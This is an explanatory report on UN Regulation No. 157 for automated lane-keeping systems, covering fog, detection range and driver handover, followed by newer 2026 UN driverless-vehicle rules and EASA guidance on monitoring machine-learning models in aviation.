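*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed without continuous input from the driver. The original version took effect on 22 January 2021 and allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The amended version allows up to 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes to reach a safer stopping place. Drivers may use these systems only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

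The regulation combines several graded reactions. The system must adapt its speed to bad weather, and its speed limit at any moment depends on its sensors and the surrounding conditions. Up to that limit, it must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or person, which is close to the stopping-distance rule for a car in fog. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the working group on higher speeds discussed reducing speed when the detection range is impaired.

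The system must also check its detection range continuously. The regulation gives the example of confirming, after the vehicle starts, that the system has detected at least one object as far away as the manufacturer's declared range. This partly solves the problem of an empty road, since one distant detection is evidence that the sensors work at that distance. But it doesn't show whether they will still work at that distance if the car enters fog half an hour later.

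Bad weather can also require the system to hand over. The regulation lists it among the unplanned events for which the system must ask the driver to take control as soon as it detects them. The steps are:

1. The system alerts the driver with a visual signal and also with sound, vibration or both. It keeps driving and may slow down.
2. It makes the alert stronger after four seconds at the latest.
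3. If the driver doesn't respond, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the first alert. It may begin at once after a severe failure.
4. It brings the car to a stop in the safest place it can reach, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s², with the hazard lights on.

At a constant 30 m/s, the car would travel 300 m during those ten seconds and another 113 m while braking. If fog has cut the detection distance to 60 m, the car has to slow down under its duty to adapt speed while it waits for the driver to take over, because the request alone doesn't make it safe.

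Before and during use, the system must also monitor whether the driver can take over. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. It must also control equipment that helps the driver resume driving, such as wipers, lights and demisting. These requirements go further than a warning on a screen, but they don't apply to systems like Tesla's FSD that require the driver to watch the road throughout.

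### The newer UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum approved rules for fully automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as the first global ones for such systems. They consist of Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, which is for countries that use the UN's system of vehicle approval.

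Neither the global technical regulation nor Regulation No. 185 yet subjects every driverless car to the same binding rules. Countries have to put the global technical regulation into effect through their own procedures, and Regulation No. 185 is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July 2026 and will treat it as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that this guidance is voluntary.

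Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the draft technical regulation as a "safety assurance" approach. Manufacturers must specify weather and lighting in the ODD, and the system must detect and respond to relevant objects within it. A manufacturer could therefore exclude dense fog, but would have to do so explicitly.

A proposed amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers describe how the system responds to failures, with options including fallback operation, backup systems, using different kinds of systems, and removing some automated functions. The accompanying draft guidance, also listed there, distinguishes normal, critical and failure situations. Fog can belong to any of the three. It may be a normal condition in which the car drives more slowly, or it may contribute to a critical situation when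 a pedestrian appears too late.

### European aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for machine learning that assists pilots or works alongside them. According to Valentin and colleagues, the guidance calls for monitoring a model's input, output and internal representation of the situation. This is broader than flagging unfamiliar images, because a model can also misinterpret an image that looks normal.

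Dario and colleagues' categories fit these targets reasonably well. ODD and OOD monitors cover the input, and out-of-model-scope monitors cover the output and the internal representation. But the terms are not settled. Valentin and colleagues use "out-of-distribution detection" for comparing the outputs of several models, which Dario and colleagues would call out-of-model-scope monitoring. So two developers could both report having an OOD monitor when one checks input images and the other checks model outputs. A certification authority would need to ask what data the monitor uses and which failures it has caught in tests.

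Aviation also requires far greater reliability than the runway experiment demonstrated. For large transport aircraft, the limit is one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Even with all three monitors running, the network made undetected errors on 10.5% of ordinary images. These rates aren't directly comparable, because one bad image doesn't bring down an aircraft. Still, a landing system with that many undetected errors would need an independent source of position, or a pilot with enough time to break off the approach.
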